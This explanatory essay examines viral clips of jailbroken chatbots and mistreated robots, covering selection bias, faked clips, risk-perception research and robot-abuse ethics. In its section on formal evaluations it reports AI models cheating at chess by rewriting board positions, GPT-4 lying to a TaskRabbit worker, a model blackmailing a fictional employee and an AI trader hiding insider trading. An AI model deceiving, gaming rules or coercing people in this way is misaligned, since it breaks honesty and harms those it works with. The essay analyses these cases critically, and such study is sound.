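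chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the chatbot fails 1% of the time, 300 tries give a 95% chance of at least one failure. One creator could make that many tries in a few days and post only the one that worked. Creators together make many more, and the table shows what happens as the number grows.

| Failure rate | Chance of a clip from 1 try | From 300 tries | From 5,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
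| 1% | 1% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 26% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 3% | 39% |

After 5,000 tries, a system that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 0.1% of the time will both almost certainly have produced a clip, so the clip's existence is very weak evidence of which rate a system has. A viewer who starts out thinking the two rates equally likely should raise their estimate of the chance that the system has the worse rate from 50% to only 50.2%. If a tester had instead announced a single try in advance and the system had failed it, the estimate should rise to about 91%, even though the two failures could look identical on screen.

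Five thousand tries is a small number for a popular chatbot. If a system failed only once in a million tries, five million tries would still have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one clip.

Counting clips would help more in judging a system's reliability than knowing that one exists. In 5,000 tries, a system that fails 1% of the time would fail about 50 times, and one that fails 0.1% of the time would fail about 5 times. But viewers don't see those totals, because creators have little reason to post the fortieth example of the same failure, and one good clip may be reposted hundreds of times.

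The formula is also too simple because real tries affect one another. A jailbreaker learns from each refusal, and a trick that works once may work nearly every time afterwards. A system can therefore fail very rarely for people asking for recipes and very often for people who have spent an afternoon trying to break it. Jailbreak clips come from the second group, so they are a poor guide to what the first group will experience.

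The same arithmetic can show that a system is fairly reliable, if someone counts the attempts. If a tester makes 300 attempts and sees no failures, a failure rate of 1% or more is hard to believe, because a system that bad would fail at least once in about 95% of such tests. A lack of viral clips is much weaker evidence, because perhaps nobody tried to make the system fail.

### Fakes, puppets and wrong labels

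The calculation assumes that the failures happened. If people can fake them, clips will appear even for a system that never fails.

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries, above search results in the United States. Within days people were sharing screenshots of absurd answers. Some were real, including advice to put glue in pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. Google said many others were fake, including dangerous-looking answers about smoking during pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars. Google had an obvious interest in disowning the worst examples, but anyone can forge a screenshot of a search page in minutes. Repeating the search may not show whether a screenshot is real, because the summary may have changed since. The real glue answer probably made the fakes easier to believe.

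Moltbook, a social network that opened in early 2026, was supposedly only for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own. One viral post seemed to show agents planning a platform where humans couldn't read what they wrote. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared it and called it "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen". Complex reports that a man named Peter Girnus then claimed to have written the post himself in 20 minutes. His claim is plausible, because leaked access credentials had made it possible to post as somebody else's agent. But it is unproven, and claiming to have fooled a co-founder of OpenAI is also a good way to get attention.

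Some people then exaggerated how much of Moltbook was fake. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes MIT Technology Review's report that "a lot of the viral comments" came from people posing as bots. Business Today (2026) turned this into a headline that the viral posts were human-written, and quoted a chief executive who told his followers that the posts "were fake".

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) traced six viral phenomena on Moltbook to the accounts that started them. Agents running by themselves act on a regular schedule, so irregular posting times suggest that a person was involved. Four of the six came from accounts with signs of human involvement, one grew out of the platform's own design, and the evidence on the last was mixed. Threads started by humans also drew more engagement at first, which would help explain why so much of what outsiders saw was human work.

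Many posts fell between forgeries and independent AI writing. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, described to Fortune (2026) "some kind of middle thing", in which an AI writes the post but a human has guided its topic. He also stressed that AI agents can perform tasks autonomously. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners on Moltbook guide their agents by writing files that set their beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some owners leave their agents more freedom than others. A screenshot of an agent declaring that it wants to be free of humans could be genuine and still omit the file in which its owner told it to want that.

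Viewers of a clip can also attribute what they see to the wrong AI system, or to an AI when none was involved. On 7 September 2026 the streamer N3on announced that he had finished his last stream as a human and was now the "first AI streamer in the world", on a never-ending broadcast powered by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a video tool from Higgsfield. He asked viewers not to make him do anything that could get him jailed, which many would take as an invitation to try. *N3on Launches 24/7 AI-Generated Stream of Himself* (Ocho, 2026) reports that after a backlash N3on said, "First off, it's not AI," and then that he had tried out an opportunity and people were still fixing it. It remains unclear what viewers had been watching. If the figure on screen had said something vile, a clip of it could have spread as a failure of GPT-6 Astra even if that model hadn't produced the words.

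Videos of robots can have the same problem. DW investigated footage of armed robots that resembled the Unitree G1 and concluded that it was AI-generated. In one scene, a robot loads a magazine into its rifle, and two seconds later the magazine is gone.

Parodies can also be mistaken for real footage or passed off as it. The production company Corridor Digital parodied Boston Dynamics' videos by showing people taunting robots until the robots fight back. PolitiFact found that people had used this footage to support a false claim that robots had killed 29 people in Japan, even though Corridor had labelled its videos as comedy. Snopes had to explain that Corridor had created the robot in another video by digitally altering footage of a man in a suit.

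### What formal evaluations add

Formal evaluations deal with the selection problem by reporting how many trials the testers ran as well as how many failed. In one 2025 experiment, researchers had AI models play chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the positions of the pieces in 74% of games, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 8%. At those rates, a creator who recorded three games with o3 would have a 98% chance of filming it trying to cheat at least once, and a creator who recorded 36 games with R1 would have a 95% chance. The two clips would look much alike, even though o3 tried to cheat about nine times as often as R1.

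In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) cite those figures in a critique of research on AI "scheming", which means covertly pursuing goals that a system's makers didn't intend. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the government, and they think researchers themselves have relied too much on striking anecdotes. They compare the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but nobody had worked out how often she would produce such an apt combination by chance. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him.

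Jailbreakers prompt chatbots on purpose, but people who retell the story can leave the prompting out. One of the best-known anecdotes about GPT-4 is that it hired a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about being blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had browsed the web on the model's behalf. The prompts and full transcript aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also encouraged the lie. Max's case is similarly hard to judge because the role of the person who helped send Max's commands is unknown.

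Summerfield and colleagues also want more control conditions, which are comparison tests that help rule out more mundane explanations. If a model wavers between two conflicting instructions about shutting itself down, they suggest checking whether it wavers just as much between two desserts. A simple control for the InsideAI video could be to give Max a banana and ask it to role-play someone who wants to point the banana at the presenter. If the arm moved the same way, the original video might show only that a cheerful reply from ChatGPT set off a prepared movement.

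Formal evaluations measure how often a behavior occurs much better than clips do, but their results depend on how testers define the behavior and apply only to the situations they chose. The chess researchers' definition of hacking included some moves that were merely unexpected, and Summerfield and colleagues note that these could have been bad moves. They also discuss an experiment in which a model blackmailed a fictional employee after learning of his affair. The experiment's designers had put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways for it to reach its goal. A percentage from such a test describes how the model behaves in that scenario, which real offices may rarely resemble.

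### When one case is enough

Anecdotes can illustrate what a system is able to do, and Summerfield and colleagues don't ask researchers to give them up. They recommend reporting how often the behaviour occurred and under what circumstances. They also quote a study of an AI trader that concealed its use of inside information. That study's researchers said they were treating their single example as an "existence proof".

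A single genuine clip can disprove a claim that an AI system cannot do something. If a company claims that its robot cannot shoot a person, one genuine clip of it doing so refutes the claim, whether the creator needed one attempt or 5,000. Defenders of public jailbreaking can fairly tell critics who ask for a failure rate that the rate is irrelevant in such cases.

However, AI companies seldom claim that their safeguards are perfect, and Anthropic conceded in its statement on Fable 5 that perfect safeguards probably aren't possible at present. In the InsideAI video, the promise of complete safety came from Max, and a chatbot can be wrong about its own safeguards, as it can about anything else. If the video is genuine, it refutes what Max told Howell, which is useful to anyone inclined to believe a chatbot's assurances about itself, but it doesn't refute any claim that OpenAI is known to have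 made.

A single case also matters more when one failure could do great harm. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon can make 300 attempts as easily as a creator can, and may need only one to work. A 1% failure rate then offers little protection, although the attacker would also have to recognize the correct answer, and the company might notice the earlier attempts. For a family whose household robot nobody is trying to trick, the failure rate in ordinary use matters far more.

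Creators could make their clips much better evidence with little effort by naming the exact model, filming in one unbroken shot, saying how many attempts they made and letting somebody else repeat the test. InsideAI could answer the main question about its video by publishing a log of each command the robot received and who or what sent it.

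## How do the videos affect what people think of AI risk?

Few viewers of InsideAI's video could have known that the robot might have had a human operator. Lam reports that many commenters were shocked at how easily a new prompt overcame the robot's refusals. One asked what would happen if similar machines were used where the risks were far higher. The clip evidently alarmed these people, but they chose to comment, and the other million or so viewers may have been amused, unconvinced or already worried. Comments are therefore a poor guide to how a video affects risk perception, meaning how likely and how bad people think a danger is.

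### Memorable examples

Tversky and Kahneman (1973) argued in *Availability* that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works because common things tend to be easier to recall, but other things also affect recall, which leads to predictable mistakes. *Availability*, an article on the Read the Sequences site, describes a 1978 study in which people thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. Perhaps because people talk more about murders, they also thought homicide was more common than suicide, when suicide was twice as common.

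Most people have never seen a humanoid robot in person. When asked how often such robots misbehave, they may be able to think of only the BB gun video, since hardly anybody posts videos of robots refusing harmful requests.

Vivid examples seem to worry people more. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia read a short story about an AI risk, such as a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. Some versions followed one victim, while others used statistics to show the scale of the problem. Both kinds of story increased concern, but the victim stories increased it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

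If the same applies to videos, a robot shooting a named man should worry viewers more than a screenshot of a forbidden answer, which has no victim. But Howell volunteered and wasn't hurt, which may weaken the effect.

### How a signal gets louder or quieter

Availability is about how one person thinks. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) looks at interactions between people to try to explain why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause huge public alarm, while people show little interest in serious ones such as smoking or radon in their homes.

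They compared news of a danger to a signal that passes through "stations", including scientists, news media, campaign groups and friends. Each station can strengthen the signal, weaken it or pass on only part of it. They listed four features of information that can strengthen the signal: how much information there is, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what it symbolizes.

A viral clip can have all four features of information that Kasperson and colleagues thought could amplify risk: volume, dispute, drama and symbolic meaning. Reposts add volume without adding evidence. The argument over whether InsideAI staged its video adds dispute, and Kasperson and colleagues expected disputes between experts to increase concern about things people already feared. They also repeat the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. Debunking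 a clip may therefore calm fewer people than the debunker hopes.

The framework also helps explain why a plastic pellet that hurt nobody could matter so much to viewers. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people feel they understand trains, while a small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause great alarm if people take it as a sign that nobody is fully in control. Kasperson and colleagues called this an event's signal value. A chatbot's insult does little damage, but it could have high signal value for someone who had assumed the chatbot's maker could control what it wrote.

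Viewers may also stop treating clips of a chatbot swearing as a warning once they have seen many that involved no harm to anyone. Personal experience can have the same effect. Kasperson and colleagues point out that driving tends to reassure people about cars. Similarly, someone who uses a chatbot every day without trouble may dismiss a shocking clip as a fluke.

Some later research supports parts of this account. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which the sense of risk grew as people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain. *How Do Terms of Service Influence Social Media User Dynamics* (2026) applies the framework to a privacy dispute on X and treats the platform as one of the stations. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes posts in which users listed one consequence of chatbots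 after another until AI seemed to threaten the foundations of society. Comments on a single clip could escalate in the same way.

The weakness of the social amplification of risk framework is that it fits almost any outcome. Researchers can say that the "stations", meaning the people and organizations that pass on information about a risk, amplified the signal if the public panics or damped it if the public is unconcerned. Kasperson and colleagues called the framework "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict anything. It gives researchers a useful list of things to measure, but they can't use it to predict whether a jailbreak clip will make people more or less worried about AI.

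### Dangerous, stupid or both

A clip could also convince people that AI is too stupid to worry about. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) reports experiments on how people judge an AI's overall ability from its performance on particular tasks. People expect AI to find the same tasks easy or hard as humans do. A person who thinks 50 is bigger than 5,000 probably can't do algebra, so people assume the same of an AI that makes this mistake. They also take success at something humans find hard as strong evidence of general ability. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the researchers' warning that an AI can fail at easy tasks and still perform well overall.

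Google's AI probably looked stupid when it advised people to put glue in pizza sauce, a mistake no sensible adult would make. A jailbroken chatbot that gives a fluent answer about toxic chemistry looks formidable, even if it only repeats a textbook and gets some of it wrong. The same viewer could worry less about AI after the first clip and more after the second.

A stupid system can still do harm. Someone who watches a chatbot talk nonsense may stop fearing a machine uprising but become more worried about a hospital using the same chatbot. If researchers asked only how concerned this person was about AI, the two changes could cancel out and the clip would seem to have had no effect. They need to ask separately how capable people think AI is, how reliable, and how likely to do serious harm.

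### What people thought after watching robots

Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020), in *I saw it on YouTube!*, came closest to testing real viral videos. Each of their 160 participants, recruited online, watched one of five clips, which ran from 46 seconds to 2 minutes 41 seconds. Two clips showed Boston Dynamics' dog-like Spot and humanoid Atlas demonstrating their abilities, such as Spot opening a door. Two more showed people interfering with the same robots, and the fifth showed a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. The participants then answered questions about the robot they had seen, robots in general and AI.

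| Average rating | Spot | Atlas | Roomba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopes for AI (1 to 7) | 5.49 | 5.31 | 4.85 |
| Discomfort with robots (1 to 9) | 4.64 | 4.22 | 3.13 |
| Familiarity with this type of robot (1 to 7) | 2.91 | 2.41 | 3.71 |

People who watched a video of Spot or Atlas were more hopeful about AI than people who watched one of the Roomba, but they also associated robots more strongly with words such as "scary" and "dangerous". A single short video may therefore make people both more excited and more uneasy.

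The results on fear of AI are weaker. Küster and colleagues combined four worries into one scale: that AI would take jobs, kill people, escape human control or lack ethical reasoning. The groups didn't differ significantly on that scale (*p* = .127). A *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the videos had no effect, and a difference usually counts as significant when it is below .05. The reported test statistic implies a *p*-value of about .04, but the effect size fits .127, so the statistic is probably a misprint.

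The researchers then compared everyone who had watched a Boston Dynamics robot with those who had watched the Roomba on nine statements about AI. The Boston Dynamics group worried more about jobs (*p* = .005). They also rated the risks of losing control of AI (*p* = .053) and of AI killing people in war (*p* = .057) higher, but these two differences narrowly missed the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance.

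Testing nine statements at once makes it more likely that at least one result will appear significant by chance. A strict correction divides the significance threshold by nine, to about .0056. Only the worry about jobs and the hope that AI will entertain people remain significant after this correction. The videos may still have affected other fears, because only about 30 people watched the Roomba, and the experiment would often have missed a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary).

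For all these comparisons, Küster and colleagues pooled the clips of people attacking robots with the clips without attacks, so the experiment can't show that footage of abuse changed anyone's attitude to AI. Seeing an advanced robot could account for the whole effect. The researchers also point out that every group watched something, and that even a Roomba may raise people's hopes and fears a little.

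The researchers did separate the clips when they asked about the robots themselves. People thought Atlas deserved more compassion and protection if they had seen someone attack it, but there was no such difference for Spot. Viewers considered Spot more conscious when nobody was bothering it, perhaps because it opened the door in that clip.

None of the robots failed the way a jailbroken chatbot does, so it makes sense that viewers came away more hopeful. A clip of a robot falling over or shooting its owner might make them less hopeful. Küster and colleagues were surprised by how much short videos seemed to shape general attitudes, but they questioned participants right after the videos, so it is unclear whether the effect lasted.

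### From one AI to all of them

A clip of one chatbot could hurt other AI companies too if it makes people distrust all chatbots. Kasperson and colleagues describe a similar case from the 1980s, when Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or because of bacterial contamination and ordered it incinerated. Rival French cheesemakers were delighted at first, but then worldwide sales of the cheese from all producers fell by more than a quarter.

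Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, tested this in 13 studies with 3,724 people. In the first, participants read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 5.32 among those who had read about an algorithm and 4.84 among those who had read about a person. People who worked or had trained in technology showed a similar gap.

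The researchers think this happens because people see algorithms as very similar to each other. When they told some participants in another study that the states' algorithms had little in common because different contractors had trained them, the gap between algorithms and people almost disappeared (4.64 against 4.45). In a third study, people were much less pessimistic about the second algorithm if a human would make the final decision.

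These results suggest that creators would do less damage to the reputation of AI in general if they named the exact model and explained how it differs from others. A title like "AI robot shoots man" could lead people to blame all AI systems. Some generalizations are justified, however. Davies reported that every leading model was still vulnerable to jailbreaks, so a viewer who sees one jailbroken would be right to conclude that the others can be too, but not that every household robot will fire a gun.

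Longoni and colleagues had people read about algorithms that made mistakes without anyone trying to trick them. In a jailbreak video, viewers can see someone working hard to cause the failure, and they may blame that person instead of the AI. The studies described here also had no group that read about an algorithm working properly. They show that people generalize more from an algorithm's failure than from a human's, but not how much a failure changes people's expectations.

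*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) included that comparison and studied deliberate misconduct, which is closer to what a "rogue AI" clip appears to show. Participants read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version the assistant followed normal procedure. In the other it installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, which got its co-workers into trouble.

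The first experiment, with 720 people, measured how likely they thought chatbot assistants in general were to behave immorally. The average rating rose from 2.74 to 3.93 on a seven-point scale if the chatbot in the story had misbehaved. Ratings of human assistants also rose, from 2.67 to 3.49, and the difference between the two increases wasn't statistically significant. This is in tension with Longoni and colleagues' finding that people generalize more from algorithms than from humans.

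In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and the questions were about all AIs and all humans. Ezal's misconduct raised the rating for AIs from 2.51 to 3.61 when Ezal was an AI, but the rating for humans barely changed when Ezal was human, from 4.05 to 4.15. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, and suggest that people know how varied humans are but see AIs as a single group. Even after reading about a malicious AI, participants expected worse behaviour from humans than from AIs.

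Across the experiments, people drew conclusions about AI systems they hadn't seen from one that they had, which is the finding most relevant to videos. The results conflict on whether people treat AI worse than they treat a comparable group of humans.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

Some critics fear that dramatic stories about AI distract people from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If they are right, a clip of an armed robot could draw attention away from those harms even if it made people more cautious about robots.

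*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested how news headlines affect what people think of AI risk, in three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Reading about the existential threat raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which people considered more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read.

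In the second experiment, however, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment showed no such drop.

This is good evidence that frightening people about one AI danger doesn't make them care less about another, at least for a few minutes. But participants could rate every danger highly, while people's attention is limited. A robot clip might not change someone's opinion of biased algorithms but still take up time they would have spent reading about those algorithms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments also can't show whether talk of catastrophe diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

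### What viewers already believe

Some of the ideas about AI that people bring to these clips come from YouTube. Padilla (2026), in *YouTube Content Creators and AI Imaginaries*, analysed 31 Spanish-language videos from 2023 and 2024 that had more than 10,000 views and titles asking what artificial intelligence is. Most creators compared AI to human intelligence, describing it as something that thinks and decides like a person, and few explained how it works. One mathematics channel was the exception and defined AI as a branch of mathematics.

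Six of the 31 videos raised the possibility of a machine uprising, in which AI might seize nuclear weapons and wipe out humanity. The other 25 didn't mention one, and the creators were mostly optimistic about AI's effect on work. Padilla nevertheless calls alarmist stories particularly prevalent, and he reproduces the thumbnail of a video called "AI says why it will kill us all. Experts agree", which had 1.6 million views.

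A clip of a chatbot making a threat could frighten a viewer who believes that AI thinks like a person, because they may take the threat as a statement of the chatbot's intentions. The same clip could bore someone who knows that chatbots produce likely continuations of a conversation, since they may see the threat as a continuation of what the creator wrote. This is a guess, because Padilla studied what the videos contained, not what viewers believed afterwards.

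*What's scaring people about AI?*, an undated Clearer Thinking article by Travis M., reports that 55% of survey participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society. Their three greatest worries were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. Overall concern did not differ significantly by political alignment. The survey doesn't show that videos of jailbreaks or robot abuse caused this concern. News coverage, films, politicians and people's own experience of AI could also have contributed, and a survey taken once can't separate their effects.

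### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have shown people a jailbreak or goading clip and then measured what they thought of AI risk, but two studies come close. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) tested questionnaires about trust by showing people videos of AI systems working well or badly. In one bad example, a self-driving car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and in another a chatbot claimed that the sky was brown. Nobody had provoked either system. Gabbiadini and colleagues (2026) studied people's emotions and willingness to use AI. They had 138 people watch a video, with or without errors, that came from either an AI or a human. The errors were in the video itself, so it didn't show an AI system misbehaving.

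A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch one of five kinds of clip:

- a successful jailbreak
- a chatbot that someone has goaded into alarming behaviour
- a person attacking a robot
- the same systems refusing or working normally
- something unrelated to AI

A sixth group could watch the jailbreak with a caption giving the number of failed attempts. Within each group, different people should watch different clips, so that one unusually funny or frightening video doesn't decide the result. The researchers would need about 390 people per group, or roughly 2,300 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than twice that many for their third experiment.

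The researchers should ask viewers separately whether AI is dangerous and whether it is stupid, about both the system in the clip and other systems. They should use systems whose failure rates testers have already measured. They could then ask viewers how many of 1,000 ordinary conversations would go wrong in the same way, and compare the answers with the measured rate. This would test Albert's hope that outrageous clips help people understand AI. If viewers' estimates were closer to the measured rate than those of people who had watched something unrelated, the clips would have informed them. If the caption about failed attempts made the estimates more accurate, creators could easily improve their videos by adding one.

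Asking the same people again a month later would show whether the effect lasts. But it wouldn't reproduce a feed, where people see many such clips, choose which to watch and read each other's comments. To study people in that setting, researchers could pay volunteers to install a browser extension that hides videos of misbehaving AI from half of them for several weeks. The comparison would probably understate the effect, because people whose feeds hid the clips could still hear about them from friends.

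## Does it matter if a machine is mistreated for an audience?

Making a video of someone beating a robot could be wrong even if it doesn't change any viewer's opinion of AI. The machine might be able to suffer. If it can't, cruelty to something lifelike might still make the creator crueller, or teach the audience that such behaviour is acceptable. Opponents reply that a robot is just property, and a few people defend harassing delivery robots as a form of protest.

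### If the machine can suffer

Nobody can reliably test whether an AI system has experiences, so the case against tormenting one depends on how likely it is to have them. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, reports that in 2025 the researcher Kyle Fish estimated a 15% chance of consciousness, and that Claude Opus 4.6 gave 15% to 20% for itself. Goa adds that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, and Pope Leo XIV both reject the idea that AI could be conscious.

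The main objection is that almost no evidence supports these numbers. A language model learns from human writing, which is full of people describing pain, so it can produce such descriptions whether or not it feels anything. The AI Torture Chamber, a project that went viral in late September 2026, illustrates the difficulty. SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) describes how someone ran Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a MacBook and injected numbers from research into how language models represent pain into one of its internal layers. At six times the baseline dose, the model wrote, "I'm broken and I don't know if I can handle it."

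Many readers demanded that the project be shut down. But if a developer turns up a model's representation of pain, we would expect the model to write about pain whether or not it feels any, so its output is poor evidence either way. People who argue from a small chance of suffering also have to say how small a chance they would ignore. Otherwise, their argument may imply obligations even to a thermostat.

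The argument is weaker for most robot videos than it looks from the footage. When a humanoid robot uses ChatGPT, the language model runs on a distant server and may never receive any data about a kick to the robot's leg. If ChatGPT could suffer, an hour of insults would be more likely to matter than a headlock. A delivery cart that only has to navigate a pavement is even less likely to be able to suffer.

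### Kant's dog

Kant's argument about animals, which Kate Darling applies to robots, doesn't require the robot to feel anything. In his lectures on ethics, he gave the example of a man who has his dog shot because it is too old to be useful. Kant thought the man had no duty to the dog but damaged his own humanity. In the same way, a person who gets used to ignoring a robot's stumbles and cries might find it easier to ignore a living creature's.

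The comparison could fail because dogs suffer. Someone who hurts a dog has to suppress pity for real pain, while a streamer who is sure that a robot feels nothing may have no pity to suppress. Similarly, an actor who stabs a colleague with a rubber knife every night doesn't seem to become more dangerous.

But people can pity a robot even when they know it has no feelings. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, asked people what they thought after watching videos of robot abuse. One answered, "I did feel bad, but that robot has no feelings." Someone who reacted this way and then kicked robots for a living would get a lot of practice at suppressing pity, but we lack evidence that this practice carries over to how they treat people.

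The philosopher Robert Sparrow avoids this gap in much the same way as Shannon Vallor. He argues that abusing a robot can be immoral because of what it expresses about the abuser's character, even if nobody else is harmed. Critics can still ask why an act that hurts nobody and changes nothing should count as more than bad taste.

### What the audience learns

Mistreating a machine on a popular stream could affect hundreds of thousands of viewers as well as the streamer's own character. Many viewers are young, and they see what someone they admire finds funny and how many others seem to agree. Even if IShowSpeed was no crueller after he attacked Rizzbot, his viewers may have learned that it is acceptable to hit something that annoys you if it can't complain to anyone. Another of Yang and colleagues' participants thought that robot abuse "sets a bad foundation for how we treat one another".

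SmarterArticles suggests that future AI models could also learn from these episodes, because they will train on the record of how people treated earlier ones. This is speculative, although AI companies do train models on large amounts of internet text.

Viewers may also learn the opposite lesson. Tolj and colleagues point out that the tone of the first comments under a YouTube video can influence later ones. If the top comment is "poor robot" and has thousands of likes, a viewer who was ready to laugh learns that many people disapprove. Or viewers might learn only that hitting robots is fine, without applying this to people, just as most people who play racing games don't speed on real roads.

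### Robots as property

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, made the best-known case against moral concern for robots in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). By "slaves" she meant servants that people own and owe nothing to. She argued that treating robots like people diverts time, money and sympathy from human beings and makes it easier to blame a machine for its maker's decisions. She therefore wanted designers to avoid making robots that anyone could have obligations to.

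On this view, smashing another person's robot wrongs its owner, while smashing your own only wastes money. Several people in the robot experiments reasoned the same way. One wrote, "Robots already have protection. It's called 'property law'." *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) quotes another participant, who asked, "You wouldn't give protection to a toaster, would you?"

Ownership doesn't settle the question, because people own dogs and can still be punished for treating them cruelly. Bryson can answer that dogs suffer and toasters don't, but then her case depends on robots being unable to suffer, which is the point in dispute. Her advice not to build machines that people could have obligations to would also come too late if a company has already built one without realizing it. The property argument has little force against Kant, who regarded animals as mere means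 to human ends and still objected to cruelty.

Bryson's concern about misplaced sympathy is harder to dismiss. Viewers can only be outraged about so much, and humans do some of the work behind these videos. If people are more upset about a robot's broken face than about the couriers it replaces, they may well have their priorities wrong.

### Delivery robots and the pavement

Some people defend mistreating robots by pointing to those couriers. Film The Robots LA, a channel that taunted delivery robots in Los Angeles, titled an August 2023 clip "Bullying Food Delivery Robots is Actually Good". The clip is ten seconds long and has little room for reasons, but the argument is easy to reconstruct. A company puts machines on pavements that the public pays for, partly to avoid paying people. Residents never agreed to this, and they can reach the robot more easily than the company's managers. Shouting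 at a cart hurts nobody and may make the company reconsider.

The complaint about pavements has some basis. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student in Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, wrote that a delivery robot had blocked the kerb ramp she needed as she crossed a busy road. She criticized the people who designed and deployed the robot, and didn't call for anyone to attack it.

Harassing robots is a poor way to pursue such complaints against delivery companies. If someone robs a robot, a customer loses dinner, and the company may be able to treat the loss as a cost of doing business. A creator who films the harassment also needs the robots to stay on the street, because the channel depends on them. And the videos can undermine the campaign by turning viewers against the protester and making them feel sorry for the robots. In Tolj and colleagues' data, the phrase "poor Austin", referring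 to one of the delivery robots, appeared 224 times.

Verbal abuse of a cart is still hard to condemn on most of the arguments above. The cart is unlikely to suffer, and shouting at a company's machine over a real grievance is closer to booing than to torture. The defense that the abuse is protest is weaker when someone damages the robot or steals from it, and it doesn't apply to a streamer who kicks a humanoid in a private house.

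### What 103,413 comments can show

To study how people react to robot abuse outside the laboratory, Tolj and colleagues collected 103,413 YouTube comments and used six programs to label each one positive, neutral or negative. Three were older tools for judging tone, one based on a dictionary and two trained on tweets. The other three were general-purpose language models given written instructions.

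When all six programs gave a comment the same label, that label was usually negative, whatever the robot's shape. Even delivery robots drew sympathy. The link between shape and sentiment, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), was only 0.03 for this group of comments and never rose above 0.09.

The "negative" category was broad, though. The instructions told the language models to use it for pity, anger at the abuser, and science-fiction fears, such as robots remembering the abuse and taking revenge. A joke about *Terminator* could therefore end up in the same category as an expression of sympathy for the robot. The older tools mostly classified such comments as neutral.

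Keeping only the comments that all six programs classified the same way removed the science fiction from the negative group. But it left just 27,427 comments, about 27% of the total, and these were probably the easiest to classify. Sarcasm was a common cause of disagreement, even between people. Two human readers who labelled 900 comments agreed on 76% of them. Much of what people write under a video of a celebrity kicking a robot may be sarcastic.

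Tolj and colleagues conclude that most of the comments they analysed express concern for the robots' well-being, but the phrases they report can't establish this. In the group with full agreement, "feel bad robot" (the programs drop small words), "stop bullying" and "poor Austin" appeared 834 times altogether, or about once for every 33 comments. People can express pity in many other ways, so the true share must be higher, but it is unclear by how much.

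Most of the comments are also a poor guide to how viewers judge abuse as entertainment, because about 61% were on two Boston Dynamics demonstrations in which engineers pushed robots to test them. About 37% were on the delivery robot clips and the clip of Kai Cenat and his friends. Viewers may be more forgiving of a test than of bullying for fun, or they may be less forgiving because a company is doing it.

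### Judging abuse in experiments

In an experiment, researchers can show everyone comparable footage and ask direct questions. Yang and colleagues published papers in 2025 and 2026 that each report on 201 people who watched a video of about 35 seconds. The two samples have the same average age, the same numbers of men and women and the same average anger. The papers therefore almost certainly describe one experiment, and the second shouldn't count as a replication of the first.

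| Robot | What people did to it | Average anger | Average guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-legged "Spider" | Tore off its legs one by one | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Two-legged "Two-Foot" | Kicked and pushed it until it fell | 4.19 | 3.46 |
| Unitree humanoid | Hit, shoved and taunted it | 4.12 | 3.15 |

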